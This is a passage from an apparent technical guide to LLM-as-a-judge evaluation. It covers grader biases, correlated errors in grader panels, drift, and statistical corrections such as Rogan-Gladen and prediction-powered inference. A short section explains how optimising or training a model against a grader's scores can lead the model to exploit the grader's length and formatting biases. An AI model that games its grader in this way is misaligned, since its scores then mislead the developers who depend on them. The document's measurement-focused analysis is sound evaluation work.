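| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The order of two replies can still affect an LLM grader's verdict when the replies differ. A test that showed graders two identical replies did not reproduce the older finding of position bias, and no model's position-bias score exceeded 0.04, but a tie is the obvious answer when the replies are identical. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, GPT-4o called 4% of them ties in a single run. When Soumik ran each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, the figure rose to 21%, so GPT-4o had contradicted itself on at least a sixth of the pairs. Some of those reversals may have been random, but Norman and colleagues found a position bias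 above 0.10 in two graders that almost always repeated their own verdicts. Developers should therefore keep running each pair in both orders.

Three of the five models showed length bias, preferring padded replies that averaged 178 words to originals that averaged 64. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter reply, but with only 50 pairs, its score of −0.12 could easily be chance. As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every model preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. The graders can therefore recognise useful detail, but three of them also reward padding. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias (below 0.011) in any of their graders, but they used different prompts and a different set of graders. Because the results conflict, developers have good reason to run the padding test on their own grader with their own prompt.

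Formatting had the largest effect, and it depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, while on creative writing Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Because markdown might be easier to read, two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four graders between 73% and 97%. The human sample is tiny, but the gap between the two Gemini models and the human raters is too large for sample size to explain.

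The replication leaves the question of self-preference largely open. In the first 50 pairs, which compared Gemini's answers with Claude's, the graders didn't consistently favour answers from their own model families. Soumik later added 100 pairs covering all the families but reported each grader's scores only in the released data. Even in these pairs, the answers were written independently and may differ in quality.

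Soumik also tried to reduce the biases. The most successful method asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on a rubric, and ran each pair in both orders. Agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, Claude's markdown bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, whereas asking only for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.49. Better agreement with people therefore does not show that a particular bias has shrunk. Running pairs in both orders can also reduce agreement. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse reply is superficially attractive, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73% to 62% when verdicts that changed with the order were counted as ties, because one reply in each pair is always clearly better.

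### A regression model of grader bias

Edited pairs show that a grader has a bias, but a developer also wants to know how much that bias affects the scores of the replies it is actually evaluating. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes estimating the graders' biases and the models' quality together in one regression.

A simplified version has two models, P and Q, and two graders from the same two families:

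score = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M + β₃GM + β₄L + β₅GL + error

- G is +1 for grader P and −1 for grader Q.
- M is +1 if model P wrote the reply and −1 if model Q did.
- L is the reply's length, in hundreds of words above the average.

The coefficient β₁ measures how much more lenient grader P is, and β₂ measures how much better model P is. The product GM is +1 when the grader and the model belong to the same family and −1 when they don't, so β₃ measures self-preference. Suppose replies of average length receive the following average scores.

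| | Model P | Model Q | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader P | 7.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Grader Q | 6.9 | 6.7 | 0.2 |

Then β₀ is 7.0, β₁ is 0.2 and β₂ is 0.4. The self-preference coefficient β₃ is (7.9 − 6.5 − 6.9 + 6.7) / 4 = 0.3. Each grader scores its own family's model 0.3 points higher, and the other model 0.3 points lower, than expected from the grader's leniency and the model's quality.

This coefficient can't show which grader is biased. Both may favour models from their own family, or grader P may account for the whole difference. Adding human raters as a third grader helps distinguish these cases. If they also put model P ahead by 0.2 points, grader Q is probably unbiased and the difference comes from grader P.

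Without the length terms in L, length bias would look like self-preference if grader P scored long replies higher and model P wrote long replies. With β₄ = 0.1 and β₅ = 0.2, grader P adds 0.3 points per extra hundred words and grader Q subtracts 0.1. But extra length in ordinary replies may bring extra content, so these coefficients mix bias with legitimate preference, and the padding test is still needed to separate them.

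Dubois and colleagues' full framework differs from this version in two ways. First, its regression predicts a hidden continuous value, which estimated cutpoints divide into the scores from 1 to 10, so the step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10. Second, the framework is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for each coefficient and narrows that range using the data. This produces a 95% credible interval, which contains the coefficient with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary for general readers, explains that the Bayesian approach avoids overconfidence when the data are noisy or scarce.

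In one example from the paper, a fictional researcher called Florence compares models A and B using her own scores and those of two graders, one from each model's family. The framework estimates a separate coefficient for each pairing of grader and model. Grader A scores model A higher than model B by more than their difference in general quality explains, but the credible intervals partly overlap, so Florence would need more data to be sure.

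Another example separates systematic from random disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha between the graders and people is below zero, but it rises substantially once the regression removes each grader's consistent harshness or leniency. The graders and people had therefore mostly been judging the replies alike, but on different scales. Because all of the data are simulated, the examples show that the method can detect biases of this kind, but not how large they are in real graders.

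### Why a panel of graders adds less than its size suggests

Taking a majority vote among several graders can reduce the effect of any single grader's biases. If nine graders each judged 70% of pass/fail cases correctly and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 90% of the time. Most of this improvement disappears if the graders make the same mistakes.

The loss depends on the average correlation between the graders' errors, φ. With k graders, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if the errors were independent. The panel is therefore worth only

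effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation (φ) between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

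The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer would need human labels to know which model is best. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

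Using models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Ambiguity explains little of the problem. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of them. On the rest, some of the models' apparent errors may be a reasonable minority reading that they share. But even on those 179 pairs, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, and on a separate test of preferences between replies it was equivalent to 1.99.

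Panels can still help when some graders are harsher than others. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2026) had models rate the severity of failures planted in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge more harshly than Claude's Sonnet and Opus models, and averaging different models worked better than running one model repeatedly. Averaging can offset differences in harshness because they point in opposite directions, but it can't offset mistakes that all the graders share.

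In the Amazon article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to graders whose outputs are highly correlated. But two graders can also agree because both are right. Kohli tried basing the weights on the correlation of errors, which requires human labels. These weights closed a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. The labels may be better used to measure each grader's error rates. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET at the National University of Singapore reports that doing so with five labelled datasets halved the largest error of its best 14-model panel.

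### Google's audit method

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing graders. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises the guidance in three parts.

1. Grade the same output several times and calculate the variance of the scores. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous.
2. Compare the grader with human experts using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.
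3. Use several graders. Give each criterion its own prompt to reduce spill-over, and run at least two models on the same output to see where they diverge.

The first part measures test-retest reliability, which can be high even when the grader is strongly biased. The second can reveal systematic errors if the experts don't share them and the sample contains enough bad outputs. Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice declining quality without immediate human review. This is the weakest part of the advice, given Kohli's results on shared mistakes. As Lagonsin describes it, the method also has no test that edits a reply to isolate one bias. A developer could add swapped, padded and reformatted replies to the first part with little extra work.

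### Grader drift

All these measurements apply to one version of a grader. Drift is a change over time in how a grader scores the same responses, usually because a new model has replaced the old one. Suppose a developer graded assistant A in March and assistant B in June, and an update in between lowered the grader's pass rate by 3 percentage points. B would appear 3 points worse than A even if the two were equally good.

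Drift can change a grader's rankings as well as its average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that scores proposals and selects the top 30%, keeping the prompts and proposals the same. The update replaced 59% of the selected proposals. The new version also gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and no later adjustment to the scores can show which of those proposals are better.

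Changing the grader sometimes affects scores more than rankings. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalisation, regraded 11 models with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.4 mini. The scores changed, but the ranking on its main accuracy measure stayed much the same. A second ranking, by how many answerable questions the models got right, changed more.

A developer may not know that the grader has changed. Soumik accessed some models through general names such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. A change in the prompt can also change how a grader scores. To simulate drift, *Who Drifted* (2026) used a smaller model in one experiment and, in another, kept the model but changed its instructions from "strict evaluator" to "exacting, skeptical evaluator".

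The basic safeguard is to keep a fixed set of responses and grade them again whenever anything changes. The responses are the same, so any consistent change in their scores comes from the grader. If the scores change, the developer has to regrade the older results before comparing them with new ones.

A fixed set can't show whether the grader scores new kinds of response accurately, so the developer needs fresh human labels for those. Netflix uses a grader to check AI-written explanations of its film recommendations. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's own account, people rescore about 300 of these a week. If the grader has drifted, Netflix retunes it, and a person must approve any change to the rubric. With 300 labels and 90% agreement, the 95% interval is about 3 points either way, so a single week's sample would catch a sudden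 failure but could miss a slow decline.

### Optimising against a grader

A grader's scores can also become less informative once a developer uses them to choose which model to release, even if the grader and its prompt stay the same. A high score can come from high quality or from a grading error in the model's favour, so picking the highest-scoring model selects for both.

Suppose a developer writes 100 versions of an assistant's instructions. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the grader's error has the same standard deviation and is independent of quality. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 7 points above the mean, but about half of that will be grader error, so its true quality will be only about 3.5 points above the mean. This happens even if the developer isn't trying to make its product look better.

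Grading the winner again on new prompts will remove a false gain caused by random errors. A gain caused by systematic errors will reappear, because the winner will still write the long or neatly formatted replies that the grader scores too highly. Training a model on the grader's scores makes this problem worse than choosing among finished versions does. Each round moves the model towards whatever raises the score, and once the easy improvements in quality have run out, the easiest remaining way to raise it may be to exploit the grader's biases.

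The blog post *Your LLM Judge Has a Length Bias, a Position Bias* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an unnamed team whose score rose from 78% to 91% over six weeks of rewriting a prompt. Users disliked the new version, which gave longer, more confident and more heavily formatted answers. The evidence is anecdotal, but it resembles the case of Wahi's optimiser, which learned to use the terms its grader rewarded.

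A developer can reduce the problem by keeping a second grader out of the optimisation and using it only for the final evaluation. This helps only to a degree, because the graders' errors are correlated and the second will often overrate the same replies as the first. Human ratings are a better check. Developers can use them to estimate a grader's error rates and correct its average score, but optimisation changes those rates by producing more of the replies the grader gets wrong. The ratings therefore have to cover replies from the final model.

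## Correcting grader scores with a human-rated sample

A developer who has grader scores and human labels for a few hundred responses can estimate the grader's errors and correct for them. Researchers call this calibration, a word they use for three different procedures.

### Three meanings of calibration

| Procedure | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the grader | The rubric, prompt or model | Human raters fail replies that promise a refund date, so the developer adds a rule about promises. |
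| Mapping scores | The score of each response | People give an average of 3.2 to responses that the grader scores 4, so the developer replaces 4 with 3.2. |
| Correcting an average | Only the overall result | The grader's pass rate is 4 points higher than the human raters', so the developer subtracts 4 points. |

A simple mapping can't distinguish between two responses that the grader scored the same. It can also be right on average but useless for individual responses. If 70% of responses are good, a grader that gives every response a 70% chance of being good is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense, but it can't tell good responses from bad ones.

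Correcting an average does not change the individual scores. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* that calibrating a grader is meant to improve its predictions, while correcting an average is meant to produce a narrower confidence interval without changing the grader.

Each procedure uses up human labels. A developer who rewrites the grader's prompt until its scores match 200 human labels needs new labels to measure the grader's errors.

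### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978 that needs only a test's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to graders. A grader passes good responses at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and bad ones at a rate of 1 minus its specificity, so

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

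Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the grader passes good and bad responses at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information.

Suppose the developer comparing assistants A and B adopts a stricter rubric. The grader now passes 72% of A's 10,000 responses and 60% of B's. Its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7 for both assistants.

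- A: (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 70%
- B: (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%

The correction widens A's lead from 12 points to 20, because this grader's errors shrink every difference between assistants to 0.6 of its true size. The errors also inflate the scores of weak assistants the most. An assistant with a true pass rate of 20% would get a raw rate of 42%, while one with a true rate above 75% would get a raw rate that is too low.

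The developer has to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each assistant, using that assistant's own responses. With the original rubric and separate error rates for A and B, the formula corrects the raw pass rates of 82% and 78% to the true 75% for both. If the developer pooled the labels and used the average specificity of 65% for both, the formula would give 78% for A and 72% for B, and A's false lead would grow from 4 points to nearly 7.

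The corrected rate is uncertain because the error rates are themselves estimates. With n grades, m₁ human labels on good responses and m₀ on bad ones, Lee and colleagues give its variance as

The variance of the corrected score is approximately [raw × (1 − raw) / n + (1 − true)² × spec × (1 − spec) / m₀ + true² × sens × (1 − sens) / m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)². Here, raw is the fraction of the n test outputs that the grader marks correct, and true is the score after correcting for grader error. The other terms come from a separate human-rated sample. Sensitivity (sens) is the fraction of the m₁ outputs humans rated correct that the grader also marks correct, and specificity (spec) is the fraction of the m₀ outputs humans rated incorrect that the grader also marks incorrect.

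With 100 labels of each class, the three terms for A are 0.00002, 0.00019 and 0.00044. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.0018, so the standard error is 0.042 and the 95% interval is about 62% to 78%. More grading would hardly help, since the 10,000 grades account for only 3% of the variance.

If people label a random 200 of A's responses, about 140 will be good and 60 bad, and the corrected rate is again uncertain by 8 points. Ignoring the grader and counting how many of the 200 the raters passed is more precise, with an interval of about 6 points either way. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than counting, for a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited number of grades. Sensitivity and specificity must both exceed about 85%, and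 at 90% the correction is more precise only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

In their simulations, with 1,000 grades and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. They also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and a tenth of the votes as the calibration sample, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates for all six models, but the average intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

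### Rare violations

Safety graders usually look for rare failures, so the base rate (how common violations are) largely determines how many of their flags are real. Here a positive is a violation, and sensitivity is the share of violations that the grader flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses violate the policy, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98.

| | Violations | Harmless responses | Total |
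|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 2.9% of responses, almost three times the true rate, and only 31% of the flagged responses are real violations. If a new model had half as many violations, the flagged rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.4%. A developer who looked at the flags alone would see an improvement of about 15% instead of 50%.

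With the exact error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true rate: (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 1%. But suppose the developer estimates the specificity from 100 harmless responses. If the grader passes 98 of them, the estimated rate is 1%. If it passes one more, the estimated rate about doubles, to 2.1%, and if it passes one fewer, the estimated rate falls below zero, which is impossible for a true rate.

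*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives how much a mistake in each of the grader's assumed error rates biases the result. When 1% of responses are failures, a small mistake in the false-positive rate biases the result 99 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. Raters would have to label about 3,900 harmless responses to reduce the uncertainty from the false-positive rate to half a percentage point either way. Labelling about 1,500 random responses and counting the failures would give the same precision without a grader.

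The grader is more useful here for finding violations than for counting them. If people check all 288 flagged responses, they remove every false alarm and find 90 of the 100 violations. The developer then only has to estimate how many violations the grader missed. The quality of that estimate depends on how well the developer chooses which unflagged responses people check.

### Prediction-powered inference

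Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses a calibration sample to correct an average, but it keeps the information that the Rogan-Gladen correction discards. In the simplest form, which Hofer and colleagues describe,

estimate = grader's average on the unlabelled responses + average of (human label − grader score) on the labelled ones.

Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of A's responses and pass 66% of them. The grader passes 69% of the same 200 and 72% of the other responses. The grader's pass rate is 3 points too high on the labelled sample, so the estimate of A's human pass rate is 72 − 3 = 69%.

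The same calculation can start from the human labels. The grader's figures suggest that the labelled sample was 3 points harder than the rest, so the developer raises the human average from 66% to 69%. If the grader is unreliable, the developer should trust this adjustment less and multiply it by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on the unlabelled responses − its average on the labelled ones).

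With λ = 0 the grader has no influence, and with λ = 1 the estimate reduces to the simple form. The two grader averages are equal on average over repeated random samples, so they cancel out and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the grader is.

The gain in precision depends on how often the grader agrees with the human raters. These are the expected shares for A, which has a true pass rate of 70%.

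| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 63% | 7% |
| Human fails | 9% | 21% |

The human label minus the grader score is +1 for 7% of responses, −1 for 9% and 0 for the rest, so its mean is −0.02 and its variance is 0.16 − 0.0004 = 0.1596. With 200 human labels, this difference contributes 0.1596 / 200 = 0.00080 to the variance of the corrected estimate. The 10,000 grades on unlabelled responses add 0.2016 / 10,000 = 0.00002, for a total of 0.00082. With human labels alone, the variance would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 divided by the number of labels, so it would take about 257 labels to match that total.

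The developer can do better by tuning the weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives the best weight as the covariance between human labels and grader scores, divided by the variance of the grader scores and by 1 plus the ratio of labelled to unlabelled responses. For A this is 0.126 / (0.2016 × 1.02) = 0.61. The variance then falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between labels and scores (0.375) times the unlabelled share of all responses (0.98), which is 0.368. The 200 labels therefore give as precise an estimate as 200 / (1 − 0.368) = 316 labels would without the grader.

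| Method, with 200 random labels for A | 95% interval | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.3 points | 116 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | 200 |
| PPI, untuned | ±5.6 points | 257 |
| PPI, tuned | ±5.1 points | 316 |

Untuned PPI can be less precise than human labels alone if the grader is poor. Tuning removes this risk in large samples, because a useless grader gets a weight near zero. In small samples, the developer must estimate the weight from the same few labels, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems with 20 labelled inputs. A test that should have produced a false positive 5% of the time did so 7% to 12% of the time. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reversing the differences, stayed close to 5%.

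A developer who compares two assistants should have people rate both assistants' replies to the same prompts and apply PPI to the difference on each prompt. On six sets of machine translations, Gao and colleagues found that using separate prompts for each system raised the variance by between 11% and 167% on average. They also found that intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM grader, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time on these data, instead of 95%. Intervals computed with PPI contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

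Using a single weight for all prompts can give a less precise estimate when the grader is more reliable on some prompts than on others. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a question about the capital of France, which is easy to grade, with one about the best way to cook a hamburger. The paper's method divides the prompts into groups beforehand, applies PPI with a separate weight in each group, and averages the results in proportion to each group's share of all prompts. In large samples, the variance is provably never higher than that of ordinary tuned PPI.

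### When the calibration sample differs from the test set

Both corrections are valid if people label a random sample of the responses under evaluation. But developers often reuse labels from an earlier model, or build a calibration sample with equal numbers of good and bad responses. Rogan-Gladen then requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration sample and the test set, while PPI requires the average gap between human labels and grader scores to be the same in both.

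Suppose the developer has labels only for assistant A and uses them to correct the scores of two other assistants. One is B, which is worse than A, but the grader has the same error rates on both. The other is a new version of A that is exactly as good as the old one but makes subtler mistakes, so the grader's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The table leaves out sampling error.

| Estimate based on A's labels | B (true rate 50%) | New version of A (true rate 70%) |
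|---|---|---|
| Raw grader score | 60% | 78% |
| PPI, untuned | 58% | 76% |
| PPI, tuned | 63% | 74% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | 80% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the exact pass rate for B. PPI fails because this grader often passes bad responses and B has more bad responses than A, so the gap between grader and human pass rates measured on A is too small for B. Tuning PPI increases the error by giving more weight to A's pass rate.

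Every method overestimates the pass rate of the new version of A, and Rogan-Gladen is less accurate than no correction because it divides by 0.6, which magnifies the unexpected rise in the raw score. Tuned PPI comes closest only because A's old pass rate happens to be right for the new version too.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their method is more robust to such shifts than PPI. Their simulation changed the share of good responses but held the grader's error rates fixed, so it could only favour Rogan-Gladen. Their Chatbot Arena test split the votes at random, so it contained no shift. They acknowledge that length or style may also influence a grader, and these features often differ between assistants. Rogan-Gladen is a reasonable choice when the calibration sample comes from the same model but has a deliberately unusual mix of good and bad responses. A new model still needs fresh labels,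 whichever correction is used.

### LLM-Rubric

The corrections so far adjust only an average. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts the score a particular person would give a particular text. The paper tests this method on conversations in which an assistant answered questions about Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

1. The researchers wrote nine multiple-choice questions, mostly with answers from 1 to 4. Eight cover qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, and the ninth asks how satisfied the user would be overall.
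2. A grader receives each question in a separate prompt. The system records the probability of every possible answer, not just the most likely one. For conciseness, these might be 10% for a 1, 20% for a 2, 50% for a 3 and 20% for a 4.
3. All these probabilities go into a small neural network with two hidden layers. Each of its weights is the sum of a part that all raters share and a part that belongs to one rater, so the network can learn that one person rarely gives a 4 and another cares mainly about citations.
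4. The network produces a new set of answer probabilities for a chosen rater. Their average is the predicted score. With the probabilities in step 2, it would be 2.8.
5. Training has two phases. The network first learns to predict the raters' answers to all nine questions, and then only their overall satisfaction.

The training data were 741 ratings that 24 professional raters gave to 250 artificial conversations. For the final test, 13 of the raters held and rated 223 real conversations with the assistants. The table shows how well each method predicted their satisfaction. The error is the root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and actual score.

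| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average training score | 0.82 | – |
| Grader's own satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| That score, adjusted to each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The grader was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. Its own satisfaction score was less accurate than always guessing the average. A better grader would probably help a lot, because the network did much better, reaching a correlation of 0.72, when the researchers gave it the rater's own answers to the other eight questions.

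LLM-Rubric's published error and correlation are hard to reconcile. On the artificial conversations, it has an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40, while always predicting the average gives an error of 0.82. If both of LLM-Rubric's figures cover all the ratings together, a correlation of 0.40 means the error could be no lower than about 0.75. Both figures could be right if the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each rater. In that case, most of the improvement would come from learning how harshly each person scores, rather than from recognising better conversations. The paper's claim that the method explains about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction should therefore be treated with caution.

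In other tests, removing the personal weights raised the error on real conversations from 0.42 to 0.60. Removing the question about whether citations were present lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08, while removing the one about redundancy made almost no difference.

LLM-Rubric has no personal weights for someone who has never rated anything, so a developer who wants an overall result has to choose which known raters to average over. It also doesn't guarantee that the average is right for a new model. A developer could treat the network's predictions as grader scores and correct their average with PPI, using human labels the network wasn't trained on.

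### Bridge

Bridge, which Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present, maps scores with a simpler and more transparent model. It assumes that people's ratings reflect a hidden quality score, and that the grader's ratings reflect a distorted version of it:

grader's hidden score = β × human hidden score + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × sentiment + …

The method converts the grader's answer probabilities into a single number for each response. It then uses regression to predict the human ratings from that number and the features the developer chooses to include. Each feature's coefficient, γ, comes with a significance test, so the developer can see which features shift the grader's scores relative to people's.

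This resembles the regression by Dubois and colleagues, but Bridge treats a preference as a bias only if people don't share it. If people and the grader favor long answers equally, Bridge doesn't correct for length. This is right if the aim is to predict human ratings, but it leaves a bias in the scores if the raters themselves overvalue length. With six graders on two benchmarks, Bridge's scores agreed better with human ratings than the raw scores did.

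### The factor-of-two limit

When there are many more grader scores than human labels, PPI reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two. Because the correlation is squared, a moderate correlation reduces that number only slightly.

| Correlation | Labels saved | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 267 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 392 |
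| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 2,051 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025). If the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The result matters most for new models, which may be better than any available grader.

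A simple pass/fail case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model answers a fraction a of questions correctly, where a is more than half, and the grader's verdicts are right equally often. The most useful grader with this accuracy catches every wrong answer and makes all its mistakes by failing correct ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is (2a − 1) / 2a. This is 0.375 when a is 80% and 0.44 when a is 90%, and it approaches 0.5 as a approaches 100%. At that limit, the grader halves the number of labels needed.

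The limit doesn't apply to a grader that is more accurate than the model, but such a grader won't necessarily save more human labels. In the assistant A example, the grader's verdicts are right 84% of the time and A's responses only 70%, yet each human label used with the grader is worth only about 1.6 labels used without it.

The most direct way around the limit is to make grading easier than answering. Chandak and colleagues found that giving a grader reference answers can make its verdicts on mathematics almost perfect. A correlation of 0.98 between the grader's scores and human labels would make 200 labels as informative as about 5,000. People have to write the reference answers but can reuse them for every later model. Developers can also choose which responses people label instead of drawing them at random.

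Another option is to accept a small bias in return for a lower variance. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. On a set of toxic comments and a set of potentially unsafe replies, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods. Applying the method separately to groups of responses on which the grader was more or less confident lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. In theory, the bias from a wrong restriction remains as labels accumulate, so an unbiased method is better for a developer with many labels.

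### Graders that save few labels

Thousands of grades can be of little use if the grader passes too many wrong answers. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to grade answers from systems that look up documents before they reply. On one set of questions, the grader passed 88% to 94% of the correct answers but also 32% to 43% of the wrong ones. For one system, it marked 57% of the answers correct when the true figure was about 30%.

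The researchers started with 200 human-labelled cases from that system and added 5,000 that only the grader had scored. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers narrowed from 12.5 to 11.5 points, and the average error of the estimate hardly changed. The correlation formula predicts almost the same result, since these error rates imply a squared correlation of about 0.17, at which the 5,000 grades should be worth only about 40 human labels. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a current one may do much better. A developer can check this in advance by calculating the correlation on a small labelled sample.

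The relevant correlation is usually lower when comparing two systems. Gao and colleagues propose choosing graders and metrics by their Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. To calculate it, a developer takes the difference between two systems' scores on each input, correlates the metric's differences with the human raters' differences, squares the result, and averages over all pairs of systems. A metric with a ratio of 0.4 saves about 40% of the human labels.

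Across the six translation datasets, metrics had average correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the human scores of individual translations, but only 0.17 to 0.25 with the differences between systems. A metric with a correlation of 0.17 to 0.25 would save 3% to 6% of the labels, though the best metrics did better than the average. The ratio also ranked the metrics very differently from the usual measures of whether a metric puts whole systems in the same order as people do. A metric can rank systems well and still save few labels, because PPI depends on how the metric scores individual responses. Even a metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher can save labels, since PPI can give it a negative weight.

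### The labels a panel consumes

Using several graders may raise the correlation, but choosing and combining them also takes human labels. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, use one part of the labels to decide which graders to try, another to fit rules that turn the graders' verdicts into a prediction, and a third to choose among the fitted rules. They suggest a ratio of 1:2:1, so 400 labels would leave only 200 for fitting.

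The most flexible rule is a table that lists every combination of verdicts and the average human label for each. If seven graders can each answer "A", "B" or "tie", the table has 3⁷ = 2,187 rows, so 200 human labels would leave most of them empty. A simpler rule gives each grader one weight and needs far fewer labels, but it can't represent cases where the meaning of one grader's verdict depends on another's.

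The researchers compared the two approaches on four benchmarks with up to seven graders and different numbers of labels. The simpler rules had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of these the difference was too large to be easily explained by chance. The table had a lower error on artificial data in which the correct label depended on six graders' verdicts jointly. Its mean squared error there fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels used for fitting grew from 16 to 1,024. Joint dependence of this kind added little on the real benchmarks.

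A developer with a few hundred labels should start with one good grader or a simple weighted average. If they then correct the panel's average with PPI, they should use labels that weren't used to fit the panel, because the panel will look more accurate on the responses it was fitted to.

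## Choosing which responses humans should rate

The corrections described so far rely mainly on random samples. But if a grader is right 94% of the time, about 94 of every 100 random labels only confirm its verdicts. Active labelling means choosing which responses humans rate by how much each label is likely to help. Developers use it either to improve a grader or to measure a model more precisely, but labels chosen to improve the grader can badly distort the measurement.

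### Labels that improve a grader

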